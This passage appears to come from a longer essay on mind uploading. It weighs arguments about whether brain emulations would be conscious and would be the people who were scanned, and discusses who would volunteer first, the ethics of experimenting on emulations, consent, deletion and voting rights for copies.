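| A mind can be copied, saved and restored | AI has already made this familiar, but it would be new for human beings |

The upload transition, as defined so far, would never start in such a world. The share of people who live as uploads would be a better measure than the share of work uploads do. It might rise over many decades, as people reached the end of their biological lives and decided whether to be scanned. Many would refuse at any price unless they believed they themselves would wake up afterwards.

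## Would uploads be conscious, and would they be the people who were scanned?

Someone who hopes to wake up as an upload needs the upload to be conscious (level 6b on the roadmap's scale) and to be the same person who was scanned (level 6c). An upload could meet the first condition but not the second if it were a new person with the same memories.

The economic part of the transition doesn't require uploads to be conscious or to be the people who were scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation up to level 6a, at which an upload can hold a job, doesn't appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption. A well-drafted contract is just as useful whether or not the upload that drafted it is conscious, so wages could fall and growth could speed up even if no upload felt anything. But if uploads aren't conscious, their poverty and deletion harm nobody, and Hanson's objection that limits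 on copying would prevent lives worth living would no longer apply.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

No instrument detects consciousness, and Chalmers thinks that even complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might not reveal whether it is conscious. He therefore argues indirectly, using a version of Moravec's imagined operation in which tiny robots replace a person's neurons one at a time until the brain is entirely artificial. If each artificial part sends exactly the signals its neuron would have sent, the person behaves as before and still claims to be conscious. Chalmers considers three things that could have happened to the person's consciousness during the operation.

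If consciousness vanished at a single step, the robots could divide that step into ten smaller ones, and then divide whichever of those made the difference. Unless consciousness fades across these smaller steps, replacing some tiny part, perhaps a fragment of one neuron, must switch off an entire mind. Chalmers regards that as extremely unlikely.

Consciousness could fade as a person's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial ones. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white, yet still praise the red of a sunset and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that a conscious being whose mind was working normally could be so badly mistaken about its own experience.

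Consciousness could also last throughout the gradual replacement of the brain with artificial parts, which Chalmers considers by far the most plausible outcome. In that case, the artificial brain is conscious, and so is any upload with the same organisation. Chalmers thinks consciousness can be reproduced in a simulation, just as a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

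The argument is weakest where it rejects fading, because people can be badly mistaken about their experience. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Hayworth (2010) describes stroke patients who lose the left half of their visual world and often don't notice. But such patients behave differently, and may leave the food on the left side of a plate, because the stroke has changed how their brains work. In Chalmers's example the brain works exactly as it did before, so the mistake would have no comparable explanation.

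The argument also applies only to perfect copies, and real uploads would contain errors. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, write down what would have to be true for a slightly inaccurate copy to have nearly the same experience:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in causal organisation

If the constant L is small, an upload with small errors would have experiences much like the original's, but if L is enormous, even a trivial error could change them completely. Nobody knows the value of L or how to measure the left side. But brains lose cells and change slightly every day without obvious large changes in experience, which is some evidence that L isn't enormous.

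### Biology, programs and circuits

The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program could ever be enough to produce consciousness. In his best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers may be perfect, but the person doesn't understand them. On biological accounts like Searle's, consciousness depends on what living tissue does, as digestion does, so a simulated brain would no more feel something than a simulated stomach would digest food.

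Chalmers replies that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and that no known difference between cells and chips would explain why only cells could. Kanai and Ma argue that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. Their test is which of the brain's internal causes the machine physically reproduces. A film of brain activity fails this test because it can't respond to new input, and a stored connectome fails because it is inactive. A giant table that lists the right output for every input would also fail if the brain's internal mechanisms matter. The test is close to the roadmap's distinction between emulation and simulation.

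Their conclusion, however, holds only if consciousness depends on causal organisation. If it depends on something like metabolism, a digital upload would not be conscious. Kanai and Ma say that critics must explain what metabolism contributes. That is a fair demand in a debate, but it offers little reassurance to someone about to undergo a destructive brain scan.

Integrated information theory gives a more specific reason for doubt. It holds that a system's consciousness depends on Φ (phi), a measure of how far its physical parts influence one another as a whole. A brain has high Φ because its neurons are densely connected in loops. In an ordinary computer, each transistor's next state depends on only a few others, whatever program is running, so the computer divides into many small units that each have very little Φ. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and Christof Koch conclude in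 *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the theory implies that a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. The same emulation of a person might therefore be unconscious on today's graphics processors but conscious on a chip with a physical circuit for every neuron. It would do identical work on both, so employers would have no reason to pay extra for the specialized chip.

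In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses the replacement argument against Tononi's integrated information theory. He imagines that someone secretly replaces Tononi's neurons, one at a time, with a simulation on an outside computer. The resulting "Twin Tononi" behaves exactly as before and keeps defending the theory until he sees a scan of his own head. He must then distrust the scan, deny that he is conscious, or change his mind about the theory. Shanahan also imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to be tortured while simulated, with the memory erased before his biological neurons resume work. If the theory is right, nobody would feel the torture, so he would lose nothing by accepting. Shanahan doubts that anyone would take the offer.

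Refusing the money may show only that people aren't certain of the theory, since even a small chance of real torture is a good reason to refuse. Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. People declare that they are conscious without first calculating their brain's Φ. Equivalent chains of causes produce that declaration in both Tononis, so it is hard to see why only one should be entitled to certainty, which is where Tononi and Koch start. Kanai and Ma add that the theory's conclusion also depends on assuming that the computer's physical components are the right parts to measure and that a system can be conscious at only one scale. The second assumption rules out a conscious simulation running on barely conscious hardware.

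Building an upload might not resolve the dispute. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests asking the upload whether it feels conscious, and expects the answer to be philosophically relevant. But an accurate emulation reproduces the processes that made the original say it was conscious, so it would say the same whichever of these theories is true. Public opinion may settle sooner. Chalmers expects most people to drop their doubts once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally. If Searle or Tononi is right, those people could give up their conscious lives without anyone ever finding out. Chalmers's argument seems better than the objections, but not by enough to make that risk small.

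### Would the upload be the same person?

Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone kills Chalmers, the twin's survival doesn't save him. The argument that an upload would be conscious therefore can't also show that it would be the person scanned.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or body does. On psychological theories, survival requires continuity of memories and other mental states. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to the original. The table shows what each theory would probably imply.

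| Theory | Destructive scan | Scan that leaves the brain alive | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The person dies | The person survives only in the brain | The person dies, suddenly or by degrees |
| Psychological | The person survives | Both beings continue the person | The person survives |
| Closest continuer | The person survives | The person survives only in the brain | The person survives |

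In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, philosophers considered whether a person would survive a machine that destroys the body and builds a duplicate. Their answers largely matched their theories of personal identity. Among those who favoured a psychological theory, 67% leaned toward survival and 22% toward death. Among those who favoured a biological theory, 12% leaned toward survival and 70% toward death.

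Chalmers's argument that an upload wouldn't be the original person begins with a scan that leaves the brain intact, so that a man called Dave is followed by two beings, BioDave and DigiDave. We would naturally say that BioDave is Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it seems strange that destroying BioDave could make DigiDave Dave. Closest-continuer theorists accept that it could, which means that whether you survive can depend on what happens to someone else.

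The argument for optimism begins with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month. He presumably survives the first month, and no later month seems different, so after 100 months the wholly artificial Dave is still Dave. The surgeons could do the same over hours, seconds or all at once, and there is no obvious speed at which Dave would no longer survive. A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages matter, just as replacing a ship's planks one by one preserves the ship but building a replica from scratch does not.

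*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) argues against judging the two procedures differently. It also distinguishes identity, which might be partly preserved, from survival, which is all or nothing. For example, surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and nobody says the patient has half survived.

Chalmers leans toward optimism about uploading but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading, which Sandberg and Bostrom expect to arrive after destructive uploading.

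The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that identity matters less than people suppose, and that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called Relation R. Dave can stand in that relation to both BioDave and DigiDave. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) discusses two other accounts of branching. On the "worm" view, a person is a whole life extended through time, so two people shared Dave's body before the scan. On the "stage" view, a person is a momentary stage of a life, and Dave has a later stage on each branch. Either view removes the contradiction in saying that one man became two, but Dave would still have to decide how much to fear the scan.

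Hayworth has far fewer doubts. In one kind of brain surgery, doctors cool patients to 10°C and stop their hearts for up to an hour, yet the patients wake up as themselves, as do people who recover after near-drowning in icy water. Hayworth concludes that a person can't consist of an unbroken stream of brain activity. He thinks a person's memories, skills and habits, which he calls the "MEMself", make them unique, while their momentary point of view, or "POVself", differs little from anyone else's. If a scan captures the MEMself, he thinks the person can wake up in a robot body.

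The surgery shows that a person can survive an interruption, but not that a copy is enough, because the patient wakes up with the same brain. To defend copying, Hayworth imagines a researcher who will duplicate John exactly and then poke one of the two Johns with a pin. Beforehand, John says he has no logical reason to care which one is poked. Once he has been copied, the John who is about to be poked is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth takes this as proof that concern for one's own future is an illogical instinct left by evolution, but the two Johns may be right to care which of them is poked. Hayworth also concedes that science can't determine which self people should value, which makes it hard to call someone's refusal to upload bad philosophy.

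### Who would volunteer first?

The way the transition begins depends partly on what people believe about survival, because someone has to agree to the first scans. Consider only self-interest. Suppose a person has R good years left, the procedure works with probability p, the person puts the chance of surviving as that upload at s, and the upload can expect V good years. Volunteering is worthwhile if

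p × s × V > R

If p is 50% and s is 30% (both invented figures), someone with 40 years left would need to expect at least 267 years as an upload, while someone with six months left would need a little over three years. Dying people would therefore probably go first, along with a few healthy people who are very confident of surviving. People who put s at zero might still agree for other reasons, such as wanting an heir. Catherine Liang, a researcher interviewed by the McGovern Institute, describes models that could serve as a "digital descendant".

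The law would also favour scanning people who have already died. Hayworth complains that nobody may begin preserving a brain before legal death, and that the delay makes the preservation much worse. The first people scanned might therefore be those whose brains are hardest to read.

An economy that can copy emulations would need only a few volunteers, and a generic emulation like the one Schons expects would not require anyone to risk their life on a scan. But any volunteers would be unusual people, and every copy would start with their belief that being copied counts as surviving. Such a population might accept deletion more readily than most humans would, which would make Shulman's superorganisms easier to form.

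Uploads' enthusiasm about having been uploaded would be little evidence that they were conscious or were the people who had been scanned. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation, pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic by definition. People who believe that their upload would be them also have more reason to fear uploading, because they would expect to be at the mercy of whoever controls the computer.

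### Suffering in the laboratory

Researchers will have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone knows whether they are conscious. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy. Sandberg recommends that we "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original, and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. Researchers could give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system.

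The principle works well for animals because laboratories already have rules that could be applied to emulations. In the United Kingdom, according to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. By analogy, experiments on an emulated mouse or zebrafish would need a licence, but experiments on an emulated fly would not.

It is less clear how faithful a model must be before the principle applies. The 2024 fly model includes most of the brain's neurons but has no resting activity and can't learn. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for a brain emulation could serve as a threshold, although they weren't designed to detect suffering. Removing pain from a model makes it less faithful, and also makes it useless for research on pain.

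Emulations would not spare living animals at first either. Gizmodo reported from a talk by Sandberg that virtual animals can replace real ones only when the models are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require tests on real animals. Sandberg expects the first attempts to use animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by vertebrates such as mice, according to Inverse.

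A flawed scan of a human brain could produce an emulation with brain damage. Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to let a biological person in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Laboratories might end up with many such emulations and no realistic hope of curing them. At today's prices, each would cost about $350 million a year to run. Researchers could instead pause the emulation and store it until someone knows how to repair it, though Sandberg is unsure whether that would be acceptable. Pausing seems better than running a mind in misery, provided that somebody has a duty to restart it, since a permanent pause is hard to distinguish from deletion.

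Once an upload exists, it is safer to assume that it can suffer, but a healthy person considering a destructive scan is safer assuming that the upload would not be conscious.

### Consent, deletion and votes

Sandberg regards destructive scanning as equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, so the person scanned would have to consent. That consent covers the upload only if the upload is the same person. If it is somebody new, the scanned person had no more right to consent for it than a parent has to consent for an adult child. A careful law would therefore require that the upload be asked for its own consent after it woke, and would let it refuse work or further experiments.

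Ordinary software testing would be hard to reconcile with such a law. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), which takes emulations as one of its main cases, discusses wrongs such as destruction, systematic deception and the infliction of suffering. Software testers routinely delete programs, feed them false data and push them until they fail.

Deleting an upload is not always equivalent to death. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it might involve suffering and irreversibly ends experience and identity. An upload deleted and then restored from yesterday's backup loses one day, which Sandberg calls a partial death. He leaves open whether an emulation with a backup could volunteer for painful or lethal experiments that current views on self-experimentation would rule out. A backup doesn't undo pain felt before the deletion, which is one reason to refuse Shanahan's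 $10,000.

Copies would also disrupt laws that assume each person has one body. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage would bind every copy, whether all of them would be guilty of what the original did, and whether an inactive backup would own a share of the property. A rich candidate could win an election by making a million copies of themselves.

*3. Uploading* proposes that all the copies of one biological person, together with the original if still alive, share one vote and one set of rights. If they split the vote equally, someone who makes 999 copies keeps a thousandth of it. That would prevent ballot-stuffing, but a thief who ran a million stolen copies could take away almost all of the victim's vote unless the law excluded those copies. Copies who had lived apart for fifty years might also agree on very little.

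The proposal goes too far in giving the copies a single unit of moral worth to share. Kanai and Ma argue that two systems with the same organisation are two instances of a conscious process, just as two similar brains are not one person. If uploads can feel pain, hurting a thousand copies causes a thousand pains. A legislature could reasonably divide one vote among the copies while protecting each from cruelty as fully as anyone else.
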